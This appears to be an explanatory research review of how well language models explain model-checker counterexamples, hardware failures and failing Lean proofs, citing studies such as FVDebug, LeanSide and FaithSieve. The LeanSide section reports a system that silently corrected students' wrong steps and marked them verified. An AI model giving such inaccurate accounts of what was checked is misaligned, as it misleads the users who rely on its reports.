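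The seven environments include the slippery grid, a puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a stock-trading task and a dam-control task. The researchers chose up to 20 test cases per kind of question, favouring those that should be hard, such as two states with nearly equal chances of success. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. The very small Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% scored by random answers.

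The small model's below-chance result is weak evidence that it was systematically wrong, and it is safer to conclude that it was guessing. In four environments, every score for the more-promising and safer-state questions is either 0 or 1, which suggests that each rests on a single test case. Without these scores, the small model gets about 50% and random answers get about 47%. On randomly chosen cases, the two were also close, at 55% and 54%.

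The averages also hide large differences between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle and 98% on the water-jug puzzle, but 59% on a scheduling task with random delays, where random answers scored 53%. The model may have already known the answers to the two puzzles, which appear in many books and websites. The puzzles also involve no chance, which makes them easier to work through.

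Gross and Spieker describe passing as necessary for faithful explanations, since a model that doesn't know which action is best can't truthfully explain why one was chosen. Passing is not sufficient, because a model that ranks four actions correctly could still give a false reason for the ranking. The models filled in short, fixed answer forms and never wrote an explanation.

Even the claim of necessity doesn't apply to explaining a tool's report. The models were given a description of the environment in words and had to work out the answers themselves. Someone asking about a counterexample can give it to the model, which may be able to repeat a probability that Storm has printed even if it can't calculate one. The test is more relevant when an explanation goes beyond the report, for instance by claiming that another action would have been safer.

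### Newer models and longer traces

All four general models in the J.P. Morgan study have newer successors, and nobody appears to have published the same test on those. The closest evidence comes from studies of plain copying, and it is mixed.

Current models are very good at copying text that doesn't repeat. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in October that leading models reproduce random strings of letters almost perfectly. They should therefore have little trouble with a handful of distinct state names, and the misspellings in the J.P. Morgan study may be less common now.

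But on strings with long runs of the same letter, the models in that study often stopped too early or kept going too long. This is probably because a model copies by finding the place in the source that matches what it has just written and continuing from there, so it loses its position when many places look the same.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found the same weakness in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked the models to copy strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements from simulated experiments into Python lists. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs, even those far shorter than the models' limits. In a separate test, they repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. The more repetitive the string remained, the worse the models copied it.

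Hardware traces look much more like those strings than like a list of compliance states. A clock signal alternates between 0 and 1 for the whole run, and a controller may stay in the same state for 40 cycles before anything happens. An explanation that miscounts these as 39 points the engineer to the wrong cycle. The short certificates in the J.P. Morgan study would rarely reveal this kind of error.

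Smaller models also make mistakes when copying ordinary text. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce exact passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models typically erred by writing a plausible but wrong word in the middle of a passage or by failing to stop at its end. Adding a component that controls when to copy and when to stop raised the share of exact copies by a relative 35% or so across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) recommends leaving exact copying to ordinary software. For a counterexample, a program would insert the values and the model would write only the text around them.

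Following a trace requires seeing how each step leads to the next, which copying does not require. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the complete rules of a small state machine and a series of inputs, then asking for the output and the next state at every step. In the current version of the study, which covers 1,500 cases, DeepSeek R1 got 96% of the steps right and 88% of the traces entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83% of the steps and 74% of the traces.

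Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on single steps, nearly as high as Sonnet, but got only 33% of the traces entirely right because its errors were spread across many traces. The scoring program gave zero to answers it could not parse, so some of the failures may be formatting problems.

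## Do models find the right cause of a counterexample?

An explanation can restate a trace accurately without explaining the failure. "x starts at 3 and falls by 1 each cycle until it reaches −1" is true of the countdown circuit, but it doesn't explain why the count didn't stop at 0. *CIll* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes inductive invariants. Since most values in a long trace have nothing to do with the failure, the system first removes the irrelevant values. The model then looks up the signals it needs by name.

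Deciding which facts are relevant requires some account of what a cause is. Verification researchers developed two such accounts long before language models could write explanations.

### The nearest run that passes

The first account comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, an effect depends on a cause if the effect is also absent in the most similar situations that lack the cause. *Error explanation with distance metrics* (Groce, Chaki and colleagues, 2005) applies this idea to runs of a program. Its tool takes a failing run of a C program, searches for a passing run that differs in as few variable assignments as possible, and reports the differences as the explanation.

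One of their examples should find the smallest and largest of three inputs. The variables `least` and `most` both start at the first input, and the program ends by asserting that `least` ≤ `most`. One line is wrong:

```
if (least > input2)
    most = input2;    // should be: least = input2
```

The model checker finds a failing run with the inputs 1, 0 and 1. Since 1 is greater than 0, the condition is true and the faulty line sets `most` to 0, so the assertion 1 ≤ 0 fails. In the nearest passing run, the second input is 1. The condition is false, so the faulty line does not run and `most` stays at 1. Apart from some values in code that does not run, the two runs differ in the second input, the condition and the final value of `most`. These differences show the programmer where the faulty line is, but not how to correct it.

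The nearest passing run can also be useless. Groce and colleagues tried the tool on five faulty versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance program. One version had > where the correct program had ≥, and it violated a property of the form "if A, then B". The nearest passing run made A false, so the property held whether or not B did. When the researchers required A to hold, the first computed value that differed between the failing and passing runs was on the faulty line.

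Four of the five versions needed added assumptions of this kind. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how much of the program an ideal reader could skip. Without the assumptions, the final explanations averaged 0.18, worse than the raw counterexamples (0.42). With them, the four versions averaged 0.91.

Comparing two runs can't pinpoint missing code, because the runs can't differ in a line that doesn't exist. When the bug in an operating-system kernel was an absent `return` statement, the tool could only narrow the fault down to the four lines where the statement belonged.

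Sometimes two passing runs are equally close to the failing one. In another of their examples, changing either of two inputs makes the assertion hold, and the tool picks one arbitrarily. A language model that named the other input would be just as correct.

### Causes within the trace

The second account needs only the trace and the property, not the design. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) takes it from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The account starts from a test of whether the failure would have disappeared if a given value had been different.

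The simple test fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the simple test her throw was not a cause. Halpern and Pearl allow other facts to be changed before the test is applied. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) points out that the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause too, unless the description of the case includes whose rock hit first.

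Beer and colleagues treat each signal's value in each cycle as a possible cause. A value is a cause if other values in the trace can be changed so that the property still fails, but flipping this value as well would remove the failure. They look only at the trace up to its first failure. Suppose a signal p must always be 1, and its values from cycle 0 onwards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The only cause is the 0 in cycle 2, because the 0 in cycle 3 comes after the first failure.

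Now suppose that two signals, a and b, must both be 1 in every cycle, and both are 0 in cycle 0:

| a | b | Property in cycle 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails (the actual trace) |
| 1 | 0 | fails |
| 0 | 1 | fails |
| 1 | 1 | holds |

Changing either signal alone does not prevent the failure. But if b were 1, the outcome would depend on a, and if a were 1, it would depend on b, so both are causes. Chockler describes a measure of this called the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other values that must change before the outcome depends on the given value. Here a and b each have a responsibility of 1/2. The explanation "it failed because a was 0" is true, but an engineer who corrects only a will see the same property fail again.

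IBM built a version of this method into its verification platform RuleBase, which marks the causes on every counterexample with red dots. Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so the tool approximates the set in one pass. In one example, it puts a dot on a signal that isn't a cause. Beer and colleagues say that the dots help users understand counterexamples substantially faster, but they give no measurements.

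The dots show where the trace breaks the property, not what is wrong with the design. The countdown circuit would get one dot, on the register in cycle 4, when its value turns negative. The dots are deliberately limited in this way because the engineer who first reads the trace often didn't design the circuit and needs to know which part of the property failed before asking why.

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) shows that, for true-or-false values, the simple test is a special case of comparison with the nearest run. Both accounts allow several correct answers for one failure, so a benchmark with a single reference answer may mark a correct diagnosis as wrong.

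### How FVDebug looks for the cause

*FVDebug* (Bai, Hamad and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is the most direct test of whether a language model can diagnose counterexamples. Its system starts from a failed property and works backwards through the trace.

FVDebug first builds a graph of causes by querying JasperGold, a commercial model checker. Each node is an event, such as "`ready_add` is 0 in cycle 5". A JasperGold command returns the immediate causes of a given event. FVDebug runs this command on each new event, going back up to 20 cycles by default, and merges duplicates.

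One of their examples is an accumulator, a circuit that adds up incoming values and should raise the signal `valid_out` when a counter reaches 3. It contains this faulty line, in which `|` means "or" and `!` means "not":

```
assign ready_add = valid_out | !valid_in;
```

In cycle 1, `valid_out` is 0 and `valid_in` is 1, so `ready_add` is 0 and the circuit does not register that the count is complete. Flipping either input would make `ready_add` 1, so both are causes by the simple test. But the bug is the formula for `ready_add`, not the value of either input. The graph can't reveal this because it only shows how values move through the design as written. Finding the bug requires some idea of what the circuit is supposed to do, which the language model is meant to supply.

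The model examines every event in the graph, along with the relevant code and excerpts from the specification. It must give at least two arguments that the event is suspicious and at least two that it is normal. It then scores the event from 0 to 1 and classifies it as a root cause or a symptom. (Researchers have also tried two-sided explanations on human readers, as in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).)

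With an ordinary bug-finding prompt, the model calculated that `ready_add` should be 0, saw that it was 0, and reported no bug. With the two-sided prompt, it argued that a "ready" signal should be high when new data arrives, and classified the event as a root cause with a score of 0.70. This example doesn't show that arguing both sides made the difference, because the published version of the two-sided prompt also includes a warning that the code itself may be wrong, an instruction to put extra effort into the arguments for suspicion, and a list of common bugs that includes inverted signals and wrong operators, the kind of bug in the accumulator.

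FVDebug then turns each suspicious event into a hypothesis. The model chooses which neighbouring events to examine, collects evidence for and against the hypothesis, and then ranks all the hypotheses. The last stage uses several prompts to propose repairs.

### What the 38 failures show

Bai and colleagues tested the system on 38 hardware failures with fixes that human experts had verified. Every method used o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Direct prompting gave the model the trace, the code and the failed property. The "flat trace" method listed the signals and their values in chronological order, without the graph.

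| Method | Hypothesis quality | Repaired on first try | Repaired within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.783 | 60.5% (23 of 38) | 65.8% (25) |
| Flat trace | 0.474 | 63.2% (24) | 81.6% (31) |
| FVDebug without two-sided prompt | 0.953 | 63.2% (24) | 86.8% (33) |
| FVDebug | 0.956 | 71.1% (27) | 86.8% (33) |

The repair figures are more reliable than the hypothesis scores because JasperGold checked each repaired design, whereas a language model scored the hypotheses by comparing them with the known answer.

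That score averages four marks: relevance, precision, correctness, and whether the hypothesis includes a timeline of the failure. The scoring prompt specifies higher marks for detailed timelines and no penalty for length. A hypothesis without a timeline should get at most 0.3 on the timeline mark, so its average can't exceed 0.825 even if it names the exact cause. FVDebug builds timelines by design, so some of its lead over direct prompting may come from the format. Format is unlikely to explain all the differences, though, because the flat-trace method also presented events in order and scored by far the lowest.

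The quality score also uses the best hypothesis, wherever it appears in the ranking, but a hurried engineer may read only the first. Another of the paper's measures takes 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant hypothesis and averages this over all failures. FVDebug scored 0.858, which implies that its top hypothesis was relevant in between 72% and 86% of failures. The range for direct prompting is 61% to 81%.

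The published report on the accumulator attributes the failure to the control logic in general in its top hypothesis, which has 48.5% confidence. Its second hypothesis, with 46.9%, identifies the faulty line but gets the mechanism backwards. The report says that the "or" blocks the count when `valid_in` is 0, but `!valid_in` is then 1, so `ready_add` is 1 and nothing is blocked. The report also proposes a repair to the right line with 90% confidence.

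The flat-trace method diagnosed failures much worse than direct prompting but repaired six more designs within five tries, possibly because its suggestions were more varied. Its four tries after the first repaired seven more designs, compared with two for direct prompting. An edit can pass the formal check without a good diagnosis behind it, so repair rates are a poor substitute for grading the diagnoses.

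Without the two-sided prompt, the quality of the best hypothesis barely changed (0.953 against 0.956), and three fewer failures were repaired on the first try. With only 38 failures, that difference could easily be chance. The paper also reports that quality fell to 0.795 without the stage that explores hypotheses. But the repair rates in that comparison, 64.3% and 82.1%, fit 18 and 23 out of 28 and no whole numbers out of 38, so this version may have been tested on fewer failures.

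### Larger designs

Scores were lower on two failures from CVA6, an open-source processor. FVDebug's hypothesis quality was 0.713, compared with 0.575 for direct prompting and 0.475 for the flat trace. Such failures need changes to several lines, and Bai and colleagues leave repairing them automatically to future work.

FVDebug also analyzed two failures from NVIDIA's own designs, each with more than 550,000 lines of code. In one, a counter in the verification setup left out one of the places where tokens entered the design. In the other, a queue overflowed because the setup allowed inputs it should have ruled out. FVDebug took four to six minutes per failure, and an expert rated one diagnosis an "excellent match" and the other a "strong match".

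In both cases the fault was in the verification setup, not the circuit. Treating the counterexample as proof of a faulty circuit would have sent the engineer to the wrong code. FVDebug's ranking prompt could encourage that mistake, because it favours specific bugs in the circuit's code over vague problems with the constraints. FVDebug still found the right cause both times, but two cases reveal little about how often it would.

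### One right answer in five

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a higher success rate in *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, where o3-mini found the cause in all 34 faulty hardware designs. None of these failures was a counterexample from a model checker. Nineteen came from synthesis, the step that turns hardware code into a circuit, and included missing semicolons and undeclared signals. The other 15 came from simulation, where a test gave the wrong output.

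Each model answered five times per failure, and the researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer was "correct and complete" if it was factual, explained the root cause and described a way to fix it. A model passed if at least one of its five answers met this standard.

The 100% therefore means that o3-mini gave at least one good answer for every failure, which is much easier than being right every time. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each attempt at every problem, with independent attempts, would give at least one right answer in five attempts on about 99% of problems, because 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

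Someone who reads a single explanation needs the average over all the answers:

| Model | Simulation: one of five correct | Simulation: average answer | Synthesis: average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 15% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 80% | 97% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 87% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 84% | 98% |

About one in eight of o3-mini's explanations of simulation failures was wrong or incomplete. Asking five times doesn't solve this, because the reader still has to work out which answers are right. Adding passages from textbooks and manuals to the prompt raised o3-mini's average score to 92% on simulation failures and 100% on synthesis errors.

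At least five of o3-mini's 75 answers about simulation failures contained no inaccuracies but did not fully diagnose the failure. Seventy answers had no inaccuracies, but only 65 were correct and complete.

In one of the simulation failures, a circuit that adds binary digits produced no carry when it should have. The code combined two intermediate carries with "and" instead of "or". DeepSeek R1 found this error and explained why either carry should be enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly claimed that two sources were driving the same input and recommended rewiring a part that worked.

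These failures are probably easier to diagnose than a counterexample. For synthesis errors, the prompt gave the line number of the error. For simulation failures, the test's message usually gave the expected output, and one included a possible cause, "Likely feedback wiring issue." The models never had to search a long trace for the few values that mattered. The researchers describe most of the bugs as simple and mention no independent check of their grading.

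### Newer systems mostly report repairs

Models have improved a great deal since o3-mini, but few newer studies grade the diagnosis itself. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in October in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*. They warn against confusing three tasks: finding the suspicious code, explaining how it caused the failure, and repairing it. Their main tables compare 25 systems and list root-cause analysis as an explicit output for only three, including FVDebug. For the other two, which deal with timing violations and faulty assertions, the survey gives only repair rates.

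Repair rates are often high. Clover, which combines a language model with a solver, repaired 31 of 32 faulty designs in a standard benchmark. VeriTrace comes closer to diagnosis, since one of its agents forms hypotheses and chooses which signals and cycles to inspect before another makes the repair. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed every task in a hardware code generation benchmark. Both scores depend on whether the final code behaves correctly in the available tests, so a wrong hypothesis does not lower the score if the repair works. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) uses a stricter check, feeding counterexamples back to a model until a formal tool proves the design correct, but this also tests only the repair.

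Some systems have separate scores for locating the fault. According to Zheng and colleagues, LiK, a model trained for this purpose, named the right location on its first attempt in 93% of 102 cases, compared with 78% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Giving LiK's locations to GPT-3.5 raised its repair rate from 40% to 59%, so a correct location is useful even without an explanation. Such findings can be unreliable when no failed check guides the search. MARVEL, which searches chip designs for security flaws, produced 51 reports, of which 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were hallucinations.

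Krishnamurthy and colleagues check whether a model's explanation of a counterexample gives the right failure mechanism. But the software first picks out the failing property, a short slice of the trace and the most relevant signal changes, so the model doesn't have to search the full trace.

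## How accurate are explanations of failing proofs?

A failed proof gives an explainer less information than a counterexample does, because Lean's output contains no failing values and the remaining goal may even be true. Datasets such as APRIL collect failing Lean proofs, but *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest examination of whether the explanations are right. The study tested a system that lets students check their proofs with Lean without learning Lean, in an undergraduate course at the University of California, Berkeley.

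### From a student's proof to Lean and back

The student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models then take it through four stages:

1. The first model splits the proof into small claims and works out what vague references mean.
2. The next turns each claim into a Lean statement. If the statement doesn't compile, meaning that Lean can't make sense of it, the model receives the error and tries again.
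3. A prover model looks for a proof of each statement, again retrying after errors until Lean accepts a proof or the attempts run out.
4. The last model translates the Lean statements and any error messages back into English.

Researchers call the translation into Lean *autoformalization* and the translation back *informalization*. The informalizing model is given only the Lean code and the error, not the student's own words, because Guo and colleagues wanted to measure how much Lean contributes rather than how well a language model can tutor. Withholding the student's words also keeps them from influencing the restatement, a problem Amster and colleagues found when their translating model was given the intended meaning of a specification.

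If Lean verifies every step, LeanSide tries to combine the steps into a proof of the whole theorem. It can fill gaps with lemmas (small proved results) from a library that the researchers prepared for the course. Some of these lemmas match items in the grading rubric. If LeanSide can't complete the proof, the student gets an error message about the unfinished proof. If it can, but needs more than two rubric lemmas to do so, it still treats the student's proof as incomplete and offers the missing lemmas as hints.

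The researchers released 14 questions over 13 weeks of the linear algebra course. They analysed 23 two-hour sessions in which students worked on questions they had not yet tried in the system. Students thought aloud, used no AI tools, and revised their proofs after each round of feedback. They submitted 137 proofs, of which 56 were correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 were correct so far but unfinished.

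Reviewers who knew the course material compared the students' steps with the Lean code and the feedback. Two of them judged a fifth of the sessions independently and took disagreements to the instructor. The paper gives no figure for how often they disagreed.

### Silent corrections

LeanSide misrepresented 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). The overall rate of 3.5% therefore understates how often it mistranslated incorrect steps, where students most needed an accurate account of what they had written.

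In 12 cases the system corrected the student's mistake without mentioning it. A typical mistake was leaving out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Suppose A and B each have three rows and two columns. The product AB is undefined because A has two columns and B has three rows, but the product of A's transpose and B is defined. If a student writes AB by mistake, the Lean statement doesn't compile. The model receives the error, adds the transpose and tries again. Lean then verifies the corrected statement, and the student sees a green mark beside the original, incorrect line.

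The researchers had instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but the retry loop works against that instruction because it continues until something compiles. A false inequality compiles as well as a true one, so the loop doesn't push the model to repair it. Silent correction is therefore mainly a risk for slips that make a formula meaningless, since those stop it from compiling.

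Even some of those slips reached the student. One student squared a non-square matrix, and LeanSide correctly reported that only square matrices can be raised to a power. The expert reviewers had overlooked this mistake.

Most of the other misrepresented steps were vague, trivial or not really claims, and the system turned them into stronger claims than the student meant.

The model was far more reliable at translating Lean back into English, which it almost always did correctly. Of the 40 misrepresented steps, only four involved an error at this stage, and in three of those the Lean version was already wrong.

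Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) similarly noticed in *MathAdv* that general-purpose models could often explain what Lean code meant, but without running Lean they frequently misjudged whether Lean would accept it. Their test used "junk theorems", misleading snippets that nevertheless compile, so it probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary code. Still, a chatbot given a proof without Lean's output may not be able to tell whether Lean would accept it.

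### Correct steps that failed

Running Lean doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. LeanSide failed to verify 40 of the 1,020 correct steps (4%) that it had translated faithfully. Proofs in the study averaged eight or nine steps, so these failures added up, and the system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

Often the prover failed to find a proof because the student had taken an unusual route or stated a true fact that no expected solution used. In other cases the student had left out details, such as writing P = UΣV, a standard way of splitting a matrix into three factors, without giving the sizes of the factors. A human reader would infer the sizes, but the system could treat the letters as ordinary numbers, which made the equation unprovable.

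Wrong steps very rarely passed. The reviewers found one that did, and Lean had never checked it because the system had labelled it as a repetition of a known fact.

### The wrong level of detail

The reviewers also judged whether each message identified the problem in the way a human collaborator would:

| Message | When it appears | Passed review |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level error | The system could not verify a step. | 61 of 97 (63%) |
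| Error about an unfinished proof | Every step passed, but the system could not complete the proof. | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Next-step hint | Every step passed, and the system completed the proof with its own lemmas. | 11 of 13 (85%) |

A message could accurately describe Lean's difficulty and still fail this review because it didn't tell the student what was wrong. The 63% therefore doesn't measure claim precision, and the researchers don't report how many messages contained false claims.

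The figure may also be too high, because the 97 messages all seem to be about steps that really were wrong. If each of the 40 correct steps that failed also produced an error message, only 61 of 137 step-level messages (45%) pointed a student to a real mistake in an understandable way.

Guo and colleagues attribute most of the poor messages to a difference in the level of detail. A student writes one line and considers it obvious, but Lean may need a dozen smaller facts to prove it, and the error message concerns whichever of them failed.

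One student had restated several given conditions and didn't know how to continue. LeanSide replied with an error that mentioned a "conjugate transpose", a version of the transpose for matrices of complex numbers. The course used only real numbers, for which the conjugate transpose is the same as the ordinary transpose, so the student dismissed the message and submitted the same partial proof again. This time LeanSide completed the proof and returned a useful hint. The first message described where one search happened to stop, which had little to do with what the proof was missing.

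This also explains why the hints did so much better. A hint comes from a proof that the system has finished and uses lemmas that the researchers wrote to match the course, so it has no failure to explain. With 13 messages of each kind, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 3 and 11 is large.

A message can also present a limitation of Lean as a fact of mathematics. In a proof about a matrix Q that need not be square, one student used the norm ‖Q‖, a measure of the matrix's size. According to LeanSide, this operation was not defined. The student was sure that matrices have norms, searched the web, and found an AI-generated answer that began "Yes, you can". Both answers were partly right, because matrices have several norms and ‖Q‖ has no definite meaning until the writer chooses one. A better explanation would have been "You need to say which norm you mean".

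The student worked this out only after reading in the next message that a matrix cannot equal a single number. That led the student back to the search result, which named specific norms further on.

When LeanSide's messages worked, they could give a correct diagnosis rather than just "could not verify". One student had to find the largest value of an expression over all vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to a given vector, but gave the maximum over all vectors of length 1. After reading in LeanSide's message that the restriction should make the maximum smaller, the student immediately saw that the perpendicularity condition was missing.

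A model that sees more might do better. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-4.0 one student's problem and solution, it described the mistake at a higher level than LeanSide had. This is only one example, and nobody measured how often ChatGPT would invent a mistake. Still, the 63% measures how well Lean's own errors read in English, not how well a current model could explain a failed proof if it saw the full problem and solution.

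### What the students noticed

The researchers showed students each restatement next to their own line and asked whether the two matched. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. A student who accepted every restatement would have scored 100% and 0%, so the students were clearly reading them.

In 11 revisions, the silent corrections helped students find their own mistakes, because the verified statement on the screen differed from what they had written. Without the restatement, they would have seen only the green mark.

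The researchers describe three cases in which a student did not notice that a step was unfaithful, and all three led to wasted work. Usually the system had proved the altered claim and marked it green. Students went first to the steps with error messages and often didn't reread the green ones until they were ready to submit. By then an altered early step could already have caused false errors in later steps that depended on it. (If students disagreed with the experts on 17% of 40 unfaithful steps, there should be about seven misses. The paper doesn't explain why it describes only three.)

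Students also agreed with the experts on 91% of the accurate feedback and 99% of the inaccurate feedback. These figures are weak evidence of good judgement, because most of the accurate feedback marked a correct step as correct, and almost all of the inaccurate feedback marked a correct step as an error. Going by the paper's step counts, a student who believed all their steps were right would have agreed with the experts on about 91% of the accurate feedback and 98% of the inaccurate feedback.

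Of the 87 revisions students made after receiving feedback, 52 advanced the proof and 25 were unproductive. In 16 of those 25, the feedback was accurate but the student couldn't understand it.

These results come from one course at one university, with volunteers who were mostly computer science students, and from a system built to answer quickly and cheaply. Guo and colleagues expect stronger provers to reject fewer correct steps, but not to improve the error messages much, because the mismatch in detail comes from how formal proofs work. They haven't tested that prediction, and a model given the student's proof might be able to correct the mismatch.

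### Does the prose describe the formal proof?

Even when Lean accepts a step, the proof it checked may not match the student's reasoning. One student opened the Lean code behind a verified step and found that the equation had reduced to 0 = 0, which was not why the student thought the step held. Another learned that the prover had used the theorem's final conclusion to justify an intermediate step, making the argument circular.

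The same problem arises whenever a written proof appears next to a formal one. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Their example is the proposition in Book I of Euclid's *Elements* that if triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then sides AB and AC are equal.

Euclid argues by contradiction. Suppose AB is longer than AC. Cut AB at a point D so that DB is as long as AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two equal sides with an equal angle between them, so they are equal. But DBC is only a part of ACB, so they can't be equal.

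Mao and colleagues compare three Lean proofs of this proposition:

- One places the triangle on its own mirror image and reads off that AB equals AC. It is valid and very short, and it uses nothing from Euclid's argument.
- One, from an earlier project, follows the outline, but an automatic tactic covers several of Euclid's sentences at once, and it may take a different route from his.
- Their own proof has one formal step for each sentence.

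Lean accepts all three. If a publisher printed Euclid's text beside the mirror-image proof with the label "verified in Lean", the label would be true of the proposition but would not show whether Euclid's argument is correct.

Mao and colleagues require five things of a formal proof before they call it faithful to a written one. The numbered sentences must cover the whole text, and each must make a single assertion. The Lean version of each sentence must have the same meaning. The formal steps must come in the same order as the sentences, and any earlier result that a sentence cites must appear before the step that needs it. A program can check coverage, order and citations, but human experts have to check that each sentence makes a single assertion and that its Lean version means the same thing.

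The researchers consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they argue that perfect faithfulness is impossible because written proofs skip steps that a formal proof has to fill in. For example, Euclid writes "Let AB be greater" and never covers the case in which AC is greater, but the formal proof has to show that this case works in the same way.

Filling the gaps openly is useful because it reveals where they are. Mao and colleagues found at least 52 in the first three books of the *Elements*, including two places where the translated text cites the wrong proposition. A prover free to find its own proof would not have revealed these.

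Earlier language models often failed to write in Lean what they could prove correctly in prose. A 2025 revision of *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov, 2024) reports a test in which o3-mini tried to prove 1,329 lemmas both in prose and in Lean. After up to ten rounds of error messages, 75.5% of the prose proofs were correct but only 23.8% of the Lean proofs were. The two took the same approach in 96.4% of cases, so the prose usually described accurately what the model was trying to do in Lean. For at least half of the lemmas, the prose proof was correct and the Lean proof failed. Provers have improved enormously since then, so these rates are out of date, but they show why a failed Lean proof is poor evidence against the argument it came from.

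### Why a failed Lean proof is inconclusive

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this caution into a system that looks for the first mistake in a written proof. The system breaks the proof into small inferences, picks out the suspicious ones and writes a Lean statement for each. If the inference looks right, a model tries to prove the statement. If it looks wrong, the model tries to prove the statement's negation or find a counterexample.

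In one of their examples, a proof claims that

X² + 7 = (X² + 2)² + (−1)² + (−1)² + (−1)²

Lean confirms that this is false. With X = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 12.

Each check ends as "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive". Only a proof of the opposite, or a verified counterexample, counts as a refutation. If the model finds no proof within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive. The claim may be true but hard for the model to prove, Lean's library may lack the right definitions, or the translation into Lean may have failed. None of these is a fault in the written proof. LeanSide had no "inconclusive" category, and it showed students 40 correct but unverified steps in the same form as real mistakes.

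Successful Lean proofs need caution too, because the Lean statement may not match the written claim. FaithSieve therefore has a model score each translation before anything counts as evidence:

S = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol

Here S_prem measures how well the Lean version keeps the claim's assumptions, and S_conc does the same for its conclusion. S_hol is the average of five other marks, including one for using the right objects and one for keeping the direction of an implication. All scores run from 0 to 1. A translation that loses half of the assumptions but is otherwise perfect scores √0.5, or about 0.71. A translation that reverses an implication could still score 0.8 if it lost marks only for direction, so the most important parts must also pass separate thresholds.

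Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs by GPT-4o in which mathematics PhD students had marked the first error, if there was one. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Method | First error found, or correct proof recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof and answers directly | 72.3% (253 of 350) |
| Small inferences, no Lean | 73.4% (257) |
| Small inferences with Lean, translation check loosened or off | 70.9% (248) |
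| Full system | 81.4% (285) |

With the larger model, Lean helped only when the system checked what the Lean statements meant. Without that check, the result was slightly worse than not using Lean, though a difference of five or nine proofs could be chance. The loss of 37 proofs compared with the full system is much less likely to be chance. The check mattered less for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose score fell from 74.0% to 70.9% without it, still far above the 53.7% it reached by answering directly.

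The full system's main advantage was that it reported errors in fewer correct proofs. GPT-5.4, asked directly, reported an error in 33 of the 153 correct proofs, and FaithSieve did so in 14. Each accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs. When a programmer or student asks a model "what is wrong with this proof?", the model may report a mistake that isn't there.

In 43 of its 65 failures, the full system correctly classified the proof as wrong but picked out the wrong step. The method also uses about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a direct answer. In a separate test on 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve scored 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for one direct answer and 76.0% for five.

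The translation check is unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 that did not match the original claim. The check had caught only 7 of these and accepted the other 13. Some had gained an extra assumption, some had become trivially true, and some proved less than the original claimed. The formula may be part of the reason, because its first two scores cover the items in the original claim, which don't include assumptions the model has added. Since most translations were faithful, only 13 of the 118 accepted statements (11%) were wrong.

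### What a Lean check certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the assumptions listed in the statement. Lean doesn't check any sentence written beside the statement, and their meanings can differ in several ways.

A formal statement may not match the original problem. Yousefzadeh and colleagues examined two published Lean proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One problem asked for a proof that infinitely many solutions exist, but the Lean version stated only that at least one does. In the other, an error in the formal statement made its assumptions contradictory. The proof needed only to derive the contradiction, since anything follows from one. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but neither solved its original problem.

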